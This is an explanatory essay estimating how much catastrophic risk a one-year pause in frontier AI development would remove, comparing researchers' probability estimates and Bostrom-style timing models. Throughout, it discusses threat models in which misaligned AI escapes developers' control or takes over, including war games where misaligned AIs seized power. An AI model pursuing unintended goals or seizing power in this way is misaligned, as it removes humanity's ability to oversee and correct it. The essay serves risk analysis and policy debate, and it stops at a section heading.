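# How Much Catastrophic Risk a One-Year AI Pause Would Remove

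## What a year of pause means and what is being estimated

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate halt to training AI systems more capable than the strongest existing ones, while use of existing systems and safety research continue. Frontier models are the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. People who propose a pause mostly fear that a later system will pursue goals its developers never intended, escape their control, and leave humanity extinct or permanently without power over its own future. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, gives the basic reasoning for a pause as "Safety progress takes time." Proponents think researchers could make such a disaster less likely if they had more time before such a system exists.

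In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. "A year of pause" is not much more precise, and that vagueness matters when estimating how much safer such a year would make the world.

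### Baseline risk and risk reduction

Baseline risk is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe without a pause. Risk reduction is baseline risk minus the probability of the same catastrophe with a pause, in percentage points. It is easily confused with relative reduction, which is risk reduction divided by baseline risk.

Suppose two people think a one-year pause would halve the risk, but one puts the baseline risk at 40% and the other at 4%. The first expects the pause to remove 20 percentage points and the second expects it to remove 2, so they agree on the relative reduction but differ by a factor of ten on the absolute one. Agreement on the absolute reduction can also hide disagreement about the relative one. If both expect the pause to remove 2 points, the first thinks it removes a twentieth of the risk and the second thinks it removes half.

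The relevant measure for policy is the risk reduction in percentage points, because a one-year pause costs the same whatever the baseline risk. Economists have a rough way to put a dollar value on each point, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* US policymakers value an existing life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

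Analysts can also roughly estimate the harm a pause might do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He counts such deaths against delay because a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might prevent many of them.

Comparing the cost of a pause with the value of lower risk requires an estimate of how much risk the pause would remove, and that estimate is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year pause cost the United States 4% of annual output, the same share as the pandemic. If the pause removed 4 percentage points of risk, each point would cost 1% of annual output, which would be a bargain by Jones's valuation. If it removed a hundredth of a point, the cost would be four years' output per point, which would be too much by the same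 valuation. Carlsmith puts the break-even reduction, the smallest that justifies a year of delay, somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point, but that figure is useful only alongside an estimate of the actual reduction.

A high baseline risk does not by itself show that a pause would remove much of it. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action, but this holds only for action that lowers the probability. Carlsmith criticizes some advocates of restraint for arguing for it at a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly safety work would reduce that risk. In Bostrom's models, the length of a worthwhile delay also depends heavily on that speed, and if safety work is slow enough, waiting reduces the risk very little.

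The two probabilities being subtracted must refer to the same outcome and cover a period that extends past the arrival of the dangerous systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control, while IFP's "serious risks" include AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Someone who thinks many people would survive a loss of control will give extinction a lower probability than loss of control. A pause that delays a catastrophe by a year but leaves it just as likely has a risk reduction of zero in this sense, however much the extra year of life is worth.

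### Four choices inside "a year of pause"

The effect of a one-year pause depends on whether AI development stops or only slows. *How to pace the US frontier*, written in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, describes both kinds of policy. The project is a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its strictest option would make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. The group treats this as a stopgap. A milder rule would reserve, for example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old to help with AI research. A year under either milder rule would delay progress by less than a year, because training would continue.

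Withdrawing existing systems would be much more drastic than any of these steps, and a pause as defined above leaves today's models running. Some people at the AI safety company Conjecture argued for rolling back GPT-4, according to a comment on Manheim's *What's in a Pause?*

The risk removed by a one-year pause also depends on how the year ends, because safety knowledge gained during it is worth more if somebody has to use it before the next model goes ahead. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher prefers the word "moratorium", because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Carlsmith distrusts the idea of a single block of time in which researchers make a lot of progress and after which the race resumes as before. He would rather have standards that apply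 again at every new level of capability.

The result depends even more on who takes part. A company pausing alone can use its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, for safety work, but it gets no more time than that. A company that pauses without a lead falls behind while its rivals keep building the systems it was worried about. A national rule solves this problem among companies in one country. The AI Futures Project thinks a US rule would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. The group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause, according to Semafor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as an extinction threat, goes furthest. The *Summary* of its governance research favours an "off switch" and a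 halt, backed by monitoring and possibly built through international cooperation.

Carlsmith has a small example that shows how much hangs on this, with numbers he made up for the purpose. Two countries are racing. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%; if the rival does, 60%; if neither rushes, 10%. Restraint by both then removes 40 points compared with your winning the race. Restraint by you alone, with the rival pressing on, adds 10. So the same policy at home can have a large positive effect or a negative one depending on what happens abroad. (The numbers describe going slowly in general, and nobody should read a one-year effect off them.)

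The year could also begin at different times, either now or when AI research is automated, meaning that AI systems can do the work of the researchers who build them. Bostrom favours a late pause because safety researchers could then test the systems that matter and use them as research assistants, whereas today they have to study precursors. The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late, when going too fast is most dangerous and the AIs are most useful for safety work. Carlsmith sees at least one argument for pausing earlier, which is that the world may be more dangerous during a later pause if AI has made biological weapons easier to obtain.

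Finally, people and machines that stop building stronger models have to do something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and the remaining 45% into serving customers. He then considers two pauses:

| Share of computing power | Full speed | Pause, everything to customers | Pause, freed computing power to safety |
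|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety research | 5% | 0% | 55% |
| Customers | 45% | 100% | 45% |

In the middle column, the pause eliminates even the small share of computing power that the company used for safety before. In the last column, that share grows elevenfold. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so eleven times the computing power does not produce eleven times the learning, but the two columns cannot have the same effect on risk. Strictly, the middle column falls outside the definition of a pause, which keeps safety research going. It is still useful to consider because it is the simplest version to enforce. An inspector only has to check that no computing power is used to train or improve models, whereas the version in the last column also needs someone to judge whether work labeled "safety research" really is safety research.

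### How a pause could lower the risk

A one-year pause lowers catastrophic risk only if it delays dangerous systems, people do useful safety work during the delay, and that work lowers the risk from the systems developers build afterwards. The net delay, meaning how much later dangerous systems arrive, is shorter than the pause if progress continues among non-participants or through permitted research. The estimate must also subtract any risk that the pause itself adds.

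For short delays this comes to roughly

risk reduction ≈ baseline risk × safety progress rate × net delay − added risk

where the safety progress rate is the proportion by which the remaining risk falls for each year of safety work. With a baseline of 40%, a rate of 10% a year and a net delay of six months, the product is 2 points. If the pause adds half a point of new danger, 1.5 remain. I made these inputs up to show the arithmetic, and the useful feature is that the terms multiply. A high baseline cannot rescue a pause with no net delay, and a full year's delay achieves nothing if nobody learns anything in it.

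Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from the models already in use continues. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each capability level but also means more months spent at each level. Without any safety learning, delay only adds exposure and so increases the risk.

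Three kinds of work during the pause could lower the risk. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Evaluation means testing a system for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. Testing doesn't directly change the system, and Bostrom stresses that its value depends on whether the people in charge base their deployment decisions on the results. Governance covers the rules, the institutions and the technical means of checking that developers comply. For instance, IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify what happens inside it.

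Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban, want humanity to use the time to raise human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade, so it adds almost nothing to the value of a one-year pause.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could add risk. Work may move underground or to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. A pause that comes too early may look pointless afterwards and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help. Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power, because a body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere is itself dangerous, and about democracies losing ground to authoritarian states. An estimate confined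 to loss of control would include the effect of a military shift that weakens alignment work, since that makes losing control to an AI more likely, but it would miss the separate harm of a more authoritarian world.

The benefits that people forgo while more capable AI is delayed, such as faster growth and new medicines, are a drawback of the pause but are not part of the estimate of risk reduction. The estimate does have to account for any risk the pause adds. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends, and more dangerously than it would have at a steady pace. He does not put a figure on this added risk.

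## Risk estimates by individual researchers and forecasters

Very few people have put a number on the risk that a one-year pause would remove. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have each offered a guess, and both described their figures as shaky. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, doubts that a year would make a meaningful difference. All three were writing in comment threads on internet forums. No forecasting panel or expert survey appears to have asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe both with and without a pause.

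### Greenblatt's 40% to 20%

In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that a well-done one-year pause would reduce the risk from around 40% to 20%, though he called these "very low confidence numbers". He was discussing Anthropic's strategy with someone who thought alignment might be hard enough to need a pause of ten to thirty years.

Greenblatt uses "year" to mean a year's worth of delay, with that year's resources going to safety. A company could halt capability progress for twelve months and put all its resources into safety work. It could also devote half its researchers and half its computing power to well-chosen safety work for two years, at about the time AI systems take over AI research. He estimates that this would slow progress by roughly one year. His estimate of the risk removed therefore covers some slowdowns as well as pauses.

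The 40% is the risk if the company makes only a token effort on safety, so the 20-point reduction includes the benefit of starting to take safety seriously as well as the benefit of extra time. A pause would reduce risk less at a company that already spent a fifth of its computing power on safety. Greenblatt also assumes a moderately competent organisation that takes AI risk somewhat seriously. A government order to stop training everywhere would also cover companies that don't fit that description, and they would probably benefit less from the same twelve months.

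Whether a one-year pause can halve the risk also depends on how hard alignment is. Greenblatt put about a 5% chance on alignment being so hard that it needs a pause of ten to thirty years. He said that raising this to 15% or even 50% wouldn't change his priorities, because a one-year pause is so much easier to get than a twenty-year one. But it would change how much risk the one-year pause removes. If catastrophe is certain in those hard cases with or without a one-year pause, Greenblatt's figures imply that the pause cuts the risk in all other cases from about 37% to 16%. If the chance of a hard case were 50% and everything else stayed the same, the pause would cut the total risk from about 68% to 58%. That is a reduction of about 10 points instead of 20, or about 15% of the total risk instead of half.

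Greenblatt also guessed that the Anthropic leaders who think about misalignment consider a bad outcome from it about one-fifth as likely as he does. If they put the risk at 8% and agree that a one-year pause would halve it, they would expect the pause to remove 4 percentage points. He doubted that Anthropic would have a year available for a pause. His median guess was that the company would be three months behind the leading developer when a pause mattered.

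### The disagreement with Barnett

Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next thirty years at 4%. He is very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it, partly because he doubts that much useful safety research would happen while development was paused. He gave no figure for the reduction, but he seems to expect little or none.

Greenblatt's reply, also from 2025, proposed a two-year pause that would begin around the time AIs can automate all safety-relevant work. It would go ahead only if AI would otherwise move very quickly from the level of human researchers to far beyond it, and nobody yet had a convincing solution to alignment. He estimated that such a pause would cut the risk of misaligned AI takeover "by around 1⁄2 or maybe 1⁄3". By takeover he means that an AI system seizes a large fraction of power without its developers intending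 it to. His baseline was about 30%, so the pause would remove 10 to 15 percentage points.

Oddly, two years removes fewer points here than one year did in Greenblatt's other estimate. This is partly because the baselines differ. The 40% assumes a token effort, while the 30% is his overall estimate and presumably already allows for the chance that companies do better than that. The estimates also come from two informal comments, so they may not fit together exactly. A reasonable single estimate based on both is roughly 10 to 20 points.

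Those points refer to the risk of takeover, while Barnett's 4% refers to the risk of extinction. Greenblatt estimates, again with very low confidence, that if misaligned AI takes over, half of humanity would die on average, with a one-in-four chance that everyone would. He also sees an 85% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) will arrive. Multiplying 85% by the 30% chance of takeover and the 25% chance of extinction gives about 6%, close to Barnett's 4%.

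Converting takeover risk to extinction risk also shrinks the effect of the pause. If a pause doesn't change how deadly a takeover would be, Greenblatt's two-year pause removes about 2 to 3 percentage points of extinction risk. That would still be more than half of Barnett's baseline at the lower end, so the two start from similar extinction risks and disagree about whether extra time lowers them.

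Greenblatt and Barnett disagree about this largely because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Greenblatt thinks AI could go from matching human researchers to vastly exceeding them in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. An extra year would make a four-month transition four times as long but lengthen a six-year transition by only a sixth, and in the slower case researchers would already have had six years to study the systems as they improved. As Greenblatt understands him, Barnett does not think a very fast transition is likely. Greenblatt accepts that no slowdown is needed if the transition seems likely to take much longer than two and a half years anyway. This part of the dispute may get easier to settle as people measure how much AI systems are speeding up AI research and revise their forecasts.

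In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Lukas Gloor puts the baseline risk at 70%, far above Greenblatt's or Barnett's estimate, but thinks a pause could be right even at 5% if it would reduce the risk. He does not estimate how large the reduction would be.

### Kokotajlo on one year and ten

In 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that a one-year pause right around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. He called this an initial guess that was "not super stable". He also thought the one-year pause would raise the chance of AGI going well by at least "double-digit percentage points".

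"Going well" requires more than survival. A world in which AI remains under a dictator's control has presumably not gone well, so some of Kokotajlo's ten or more points may reflect outcomes other than extinction or AI takeover.

The person he was talking to put the overall chance of doom at not much more than 10% and found it hard to see how any intervention could lower it by ten points or more. With a 10% baseline, a pause would have to eliminate all the risk to do that. A partial reply, made in the same exchange, is that the relevant baseline is the risk given that someone builds AGI, which is higher than the overall risk if AGI might never arrive. If there is a 50% chance that anyone builds AGI and the overall risk is 10%, the risk once AGI is on its way is 20%. A pause timed to the arrival of AGI happens only in those cases, so it would act on the 20% risk.

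### Estimates for longer delays

Both Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have also estimated the risk that would remain after a delay of about ten years. These estimates help show how the benefit is spread over time, but they have their own complications.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, from strong political will to almost none. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E:

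- In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI ability.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- In Plan C, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hands the remaining work to AI systems in a possibly "janky" way.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company that mostly doesn't share its concerns gets a limited amount of computing power.
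- In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort at all.

Dividing the 68 points between Plan E and Plan A by ten years gives about 7 points per year, but this overstates the average effect of a year's delay because the plans differ in much more than time. Plan D differs from Plan E mainly in that somebody is working on the problem, so some of the 68 points come from effort. The governments in Plan A have also agreed with each other and enforced the agreement, and governments that can do that would probably handle AI better even without ten extra years. Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

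The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for slightly different options. Plan D is to do nothing. In Plan C, the United States uses up its lead over China on modest regulation, which allows a delay of a few months at most. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI, and Plan S is to shut everything down. The project recommends Plan A, the US–China deal mentioned earlier, which moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in its *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal on 9 July 2026.

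Later that month, Kokotajlo discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and the plan's authors give it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance. Without a slowdown, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on us.

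Together, those statements suggest that about a decade of slower development removes at least 35 percentage points of risk, from more than 50% to 15%. If the first year brings half the benefit, as Kokotajlo guessed in 2024, it removes about 17 points, in the same range as Greenblatt's estimates. This calculation is rough because losing control of AI and "total catastrophe" aren't the same event, and the two guesses were made about two years apart. The result also depends on the starting figure. In an interview released on 13 July 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of things going "horribly wrong", and Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, cautions against reading that as the probability of extinction. Subtracting 15% from 70% would mix an even broader outcome with a narrower one.

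Plan A is also a poor model of a one-year pause. The scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029, while the two countries install equipment to monitor each other, and another in the late 2030s. For most of the decade, AI keeps improving at a restricted pace. Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe, and that this is most likely to happen early on, before scientists and regulators have had much time to learn. A one-year pause would give them only a year to learn before they had to decide.

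Kokotajlo's 2026 remarks are also somewhat more pessimistic about short delays than his 2024 guess. Asked why developers couldn't fix alignment in a few months, he said it would probably take "more than a year". He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. He hopes developers can use the slowdown to get AI systems they can trust to do research, and then run a huge number of them at a hundred times human speed. These remarks are consistent with the first year of delay being worth half as much as ten years, but only if a partial solution to alignment provides a great deal of protection.

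### What Kokotajlo's war games add

The AI Futures Project has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI systems automate AI research, and about ten begin with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says the Plan A games have gone much better on average.

The games he describes provide little independent evidence about the size of the effect, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. A player who thinks alignment is easy will produce fewer takeovers than one who thinks it is hard. The games are more useful for showing how a delay might achieve nothing. In roughly two of the Plan A games, the players limited how much computing power companies could use but didn't require them to publish their research. Few people could work with the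 AIs, and the AIs couldn't do alignment research themselves. After a couple of years the world was hardly any safer. Then a new administration lifted the limits and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. In the terms of the last section, the limits produced a net delay, but the safety progress rate was close to zero.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the figures above and the outcome each person was estimating. A dash means there is no explicit figure or statement.

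| Who and when | Outcome | Baseline | Kind of pause | Estimated effect | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | About 40%, with token safety effort | One year's worth of resources for safety | Falls to about 20% | Very low |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned AI takeover | About 30% | Two years, well timed and conditional | Falls by a half or maybe a third | – |
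| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | 75% in Plan E | Plan A: ten years, with international cooperation | 7% in Plan A | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | AGI not going well | – | One year around the arrival of AGI | At least ten points; half the benefit of ten years | Initial guess, not stable |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Total catastrophe | More likely than not, for loss of control | Plan A: about a decade of slower progress | About 15% remains | – |
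| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Things go "horribly wrong" | 70% | None | – | – |
| Barnett, 2025 | Extinction caused by AI within 30 years | 4% | One year | Little or none | Very sceptical of a meaningful reduction |
| Gloor | AI "ruin" | 70% | Unspecified | – | All things considered |

Only two rows give an explicit number for something like one year, and the smaller is "at least ten points". Carlsmith thinks a reduction of 0.1 to 1 point would justify a year of delay, so Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's estimates could be too high by a factor of ten and a pause would still meet his threshold. With Barnett's 4% estimate, a one-year pause would meet it only by removing at least a fortieth of the risk (0.1 point), or a quarter (1 point) at the top of Carlsmith's range.

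### How far to trust the agreement

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo agree on the size of the effect and also that the first year would bring a large share of the benefit. Greenblatt's risk estimate falls from 40% to 20% after one year and to 7% after ten years under Plan A. The first year therefore accounts for 20 of the 33 points, or about 60% of the benefit, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of half. Both must think that safety work gets less productive over time. If the risk kept halving every year, it would fall from 40% to about 0.04% in ten years, far lower than either of them believes. Falling from 20% to 7% over the last nine years requires a drop of only about 11% a year.

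At least on their views, dividing a ten-year estimate by ten will understate the risk in the first year. The first-year figure also depends heavily on when that year begins. Both researchers have in mind a pause at around the time AI can do the work of human researchers, so neither estimate applies to the twelve months starting today.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached similar numbers from different assumptions. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo write for the same small community and read each other's work. Greenblatt's case for a two-year pause cites *AI 2027*, the forecast by Kokotajlo's team, as an example of a very fast transition, and the AI Futures Project's plans are labeled with nearly the same letters as Greenblatt's. If both overestimate how quickly AI will improve once it automates its own development, both of their numbers are too high for the same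 reason.

The estimates also leave out most of the harm a pause could do. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that even a global pause that worked as intended would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. Barnett similarly worries that a pause could make the world less free and dynamic. Greenblatt thinks a pause is more likely to reduce the danger of tyranny. If AI improves very fast, whoever controls it could become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone else can react, and a slowdown would give others time to notice and take precautions. He considers this benefit substantially larger than the downsides of enforcing a delay of one or two years. Nobody in these exchanges puts numbers on the risk of tyranny with and without a pause.

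A forecasting panel could help with some of this by asking the same people for the risks of takeover and extinction, each with and without a specified one-year pause. The answers would show whether forecasters differ about the baseline or about what a year can accomplish. If the panel asked only how likely catastrophe is given a pause in 2028, forecasters would also consider why the pause happened. An accident that frightened governments would suggest that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, while unusually good relations between the United States and China would suggest a safer world with or without the pause. Either would shift the answer for reasons unrelated to what researchers did during the year. The panel would have to ask forecasters to imagine the same world with and without the pause, a comparison that Greenblatt's five plans don't make either.

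## Mathematical models of delay

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo offered their figures as guesses and showed little of the arithmetic behind them. A mathematical model makes the arithmetic explicit. It starts with a baseline risk and a safety progress rate, then calculates how much risk a delay removes and whether that reduction justifies the delay. The main weakness of these models is that the people who build them choose the safety progress rate instead of measuring it. A model can therefore show which assumptions would make a one-year pause worthwhile, but not whether those assumptions are true.

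### Risk that falls by the same share every year

The simplest model assumes that safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year:

r(t) = r₀ × e^(−kt)

Here r₀ is the baseline risk, t is the delay in years, and r(t) is the risk if developers launch the dangerous system after that delay. The safety progress rate, k, is compounded continuously, like interest. If k is 0.2, a one-year delay lowers the risk by about 18%, because e^(−0.2) is about 0.82.

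With k = 0.2 and a baseline of 20%, the first year of delay lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points, to 16.4%. The second year removes only 3.0 points because less risk remains. From a baseline of 4%, the first year removes 0.7 points. Greenblatt's drop in risk from 40% to 20% requires k = 0.69.

| Safety progress rate (k) | Share of risk removed in the first year | Points removed from 40% | Points removed from 20% | Points removed from 4% |
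|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 7.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The t in the formula is net delay. If a one-year pause delays dangerous systems by only six months, the 3.6 points become 1.9.

In the formula, r₀ has to be the risk on the date when developers would otherwise have launched, because safety research goes on before the dangerous system exists, with or without a pause. Suppose a launch today would carry a 54% risk, developers won't be ready for five years, and k is 0.2 throughout. The risk at launch is then 20%, and a one-year pause removes 3.6 points. It is easy to apply the same rate to today's 54% by mistake, which would give almost 10 points.

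A constant k fits the researchers' guesses badly. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both expect the first year of a pause to bring at least half the benefit of ten years, but with k = 0.2 it brings only about a fifth. The more elaborate models below are meant to represent this larger early benefit.

### The break-even reduction

Delay has drawbacks even if the pause goes perfectly. If the superintelligence would have been safe, the people who die during the extra year miss whatever it would have done for them. Humanity also spends another year exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

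Carlsmith gets his break-even range of 0.1 to 1 percentage point from two harms of delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. For the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future, he uses 0.1% a year, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would eliminate both. The top of the range is roughly right for somebody who cares only about people alive today, and the bottom for somebody who cares about the whole future of humanity. The width of the range therefore mostly reflects a disagreement about values, so better data on death rates wouldn't narrow it much.

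The bar also depends on the baseline risk. Delaying a launch that would have killed everyone costs nobody a cure, so the yearly loss only counts in the cases where the launch would have succeeded:

break-even reduction ≈ yearly loss × (1 − r₀)

The table applies this to three yearly losses. The first two are Carlsmith's, and the third is the 2.5% death rate that Bostrom uses. The figures in brackets are the shares of the baseline risk that the year has to remove.

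| Yearly loss from delay | Baseline 40% | Baseline 20% | Baseline 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (other existential risks) | 0.06 points (0.2%) | 0.08 points (0.4%) | 0.10 points (2.4%) |
| 0.75% (actual death rate) | 0.45 points (1.1%) | 0.60 points (3%) | 0.72 points (18%) |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 1.5 points (3.8%) | 2.0 points (10%) | 2.4 points (60%) |

The required reduction in percentage points changes little from left to right, but the share of the risk that safety work has to remove changes a lot. Someone with a 40% baseline who counts only present people needs the year to remove about 1% of the risk, and Greenblatt thinks it would remove half. Someone with Barnett's 4% baseline needs it to remove 18%, which is almost exactly what k = 0.2 gives, so on those numbers a one-year pause roughly breaks even. People with high baselines can therefore favour a pause even if they are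 very unsure about the rate of safety progress, while at a low baseline the whole case depends on that rate.

These thresholds are for a catastrophe that kills everyone, but Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average. Someone who counted only deaths would therefore need roughly twice as large a reduction in takeover risk to justify the same delay. With a 40% baseline and the actual death rate, the required reduction is still only about one percentage point.

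### How future generations move the bar

Giving weight to future people lowers the break-even reduction, because they lose everything if superintelligence goes wrong. They would also benefit from getting it early, but a one-year delay takes almost nothing from them, provided humanity survives the year.

If future generations get as much weight as everyone alive today, the bar is the average of the two yearly losses, 0.75% and 0.1%, or about 0.4 points before the adjustment for the baseline. If future generations get nine times the weight of present people, the bar is about 0.17 points.

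Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. He plans to include future generations in later work, and he cites his own 2003 argument that even very long delays could in theory be best if they lower existential risk. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people here "a morally glaring omission". I don't think the two contradict each other on this point, since Bostrom is answering a narrower question, but anyone who quotes his results as a general case against long pauses is leaving out the assumption that most influences them.

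Bostrom describes a small 2021 model by Binder in which it is better to wait another year as long as doing so raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of losing everything for some other reason. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

Combined with the exponential model, this rule says to launch once the risk has fallen to m/(k + m), where m is the yearly hazard. With k = 0.2 and a 20% baseline:

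- A hazard of 0.1% means waiting until the risk is about 0.5%, which takes 18 years.
- A hazard of 0.75% means waiting until it is 3.6%, which takes between eight and nine years.
- A hazard of 2.5% means waiting until it is 11%, which takes about three years.

In all three cases, the recommended pause is longer than one year, and a one-year pause removes the same 3.6 points of risk. The hazard affects only whether that reduction is worthwhile.

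### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 97%.

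That comparison leaves out the option of waiting, so the next model adds it. The yearly death rate is 1/40, or 2.5%, before launch and 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful one. The risk at launch follows the exponential formula above. Expected remaining life is the years people live before launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that a person survives until the launch and that the launch goes well. The delay that maximises it is

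t* = (1/k) × ln[ r₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch. If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once. The formula is nearly the same as Binder's rule, with a small correction because people still die after a successful launch.

Putting a range of illustrative safety progress rates into the formula gives these delays:

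| Yearly fall in risk | Baseline 5% | Baseline 20% | Baseline 40% | Baseline 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 4.5 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 7.3 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years |

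The longest delays are in the middle of the 20%, 40% and 80% columns, so both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, little of it is left after a year or two. If a 40% risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of delay removes only 0.4 points of risk but does as much harm as adding about 1.5 points, so waiting loses more lives than it saves.

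A recommendation to launch now therefore doesn't always mean that the risk is low. In the 1% row, the recommendation is to launch despite a 40% chance of killing everyone, because the risk can't be reduced quickly enough to justify waiting. In the 90% row, the recommended launch carries a risk of about 1%.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. Each one can be followed through for a 20% baseline and a 20% yearly fall in risk:

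- In the basic model, the best delay is 3.2 years.
- If people care 3% less about each further year in the future, the delay rises to 3.7 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less.
- If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 1.5 years.
- If people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lifespans, it rises to 2.7 years.

The death rate matters more than any of these changes. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year of a delay, roughly three times the 62 million a year that Bostrom cites. Most people alive today are young enough that a short wait is much less dangerous for them than 2.5% suggests. Carlsmith also thinks the rate is too high, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why he and Bostrom differ. Using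 0.75% in the basic model lengthens the best delay from 3.2 years to 8.6.

Carlsmith also objects to Bostrom's assumptions about what people want. If Bostrom's model described people's interests correctly, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. Hardly anyone lives like that, and it isn't clear that this is a mistake. Someone who values an ordinary lifespan highly and is fairly indifferent to the next thousand years will want to wait longer than the model recommends. Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion addresses part of this objection, but he still places enormous value on much longer lives.

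### A burst of progress once the system exists

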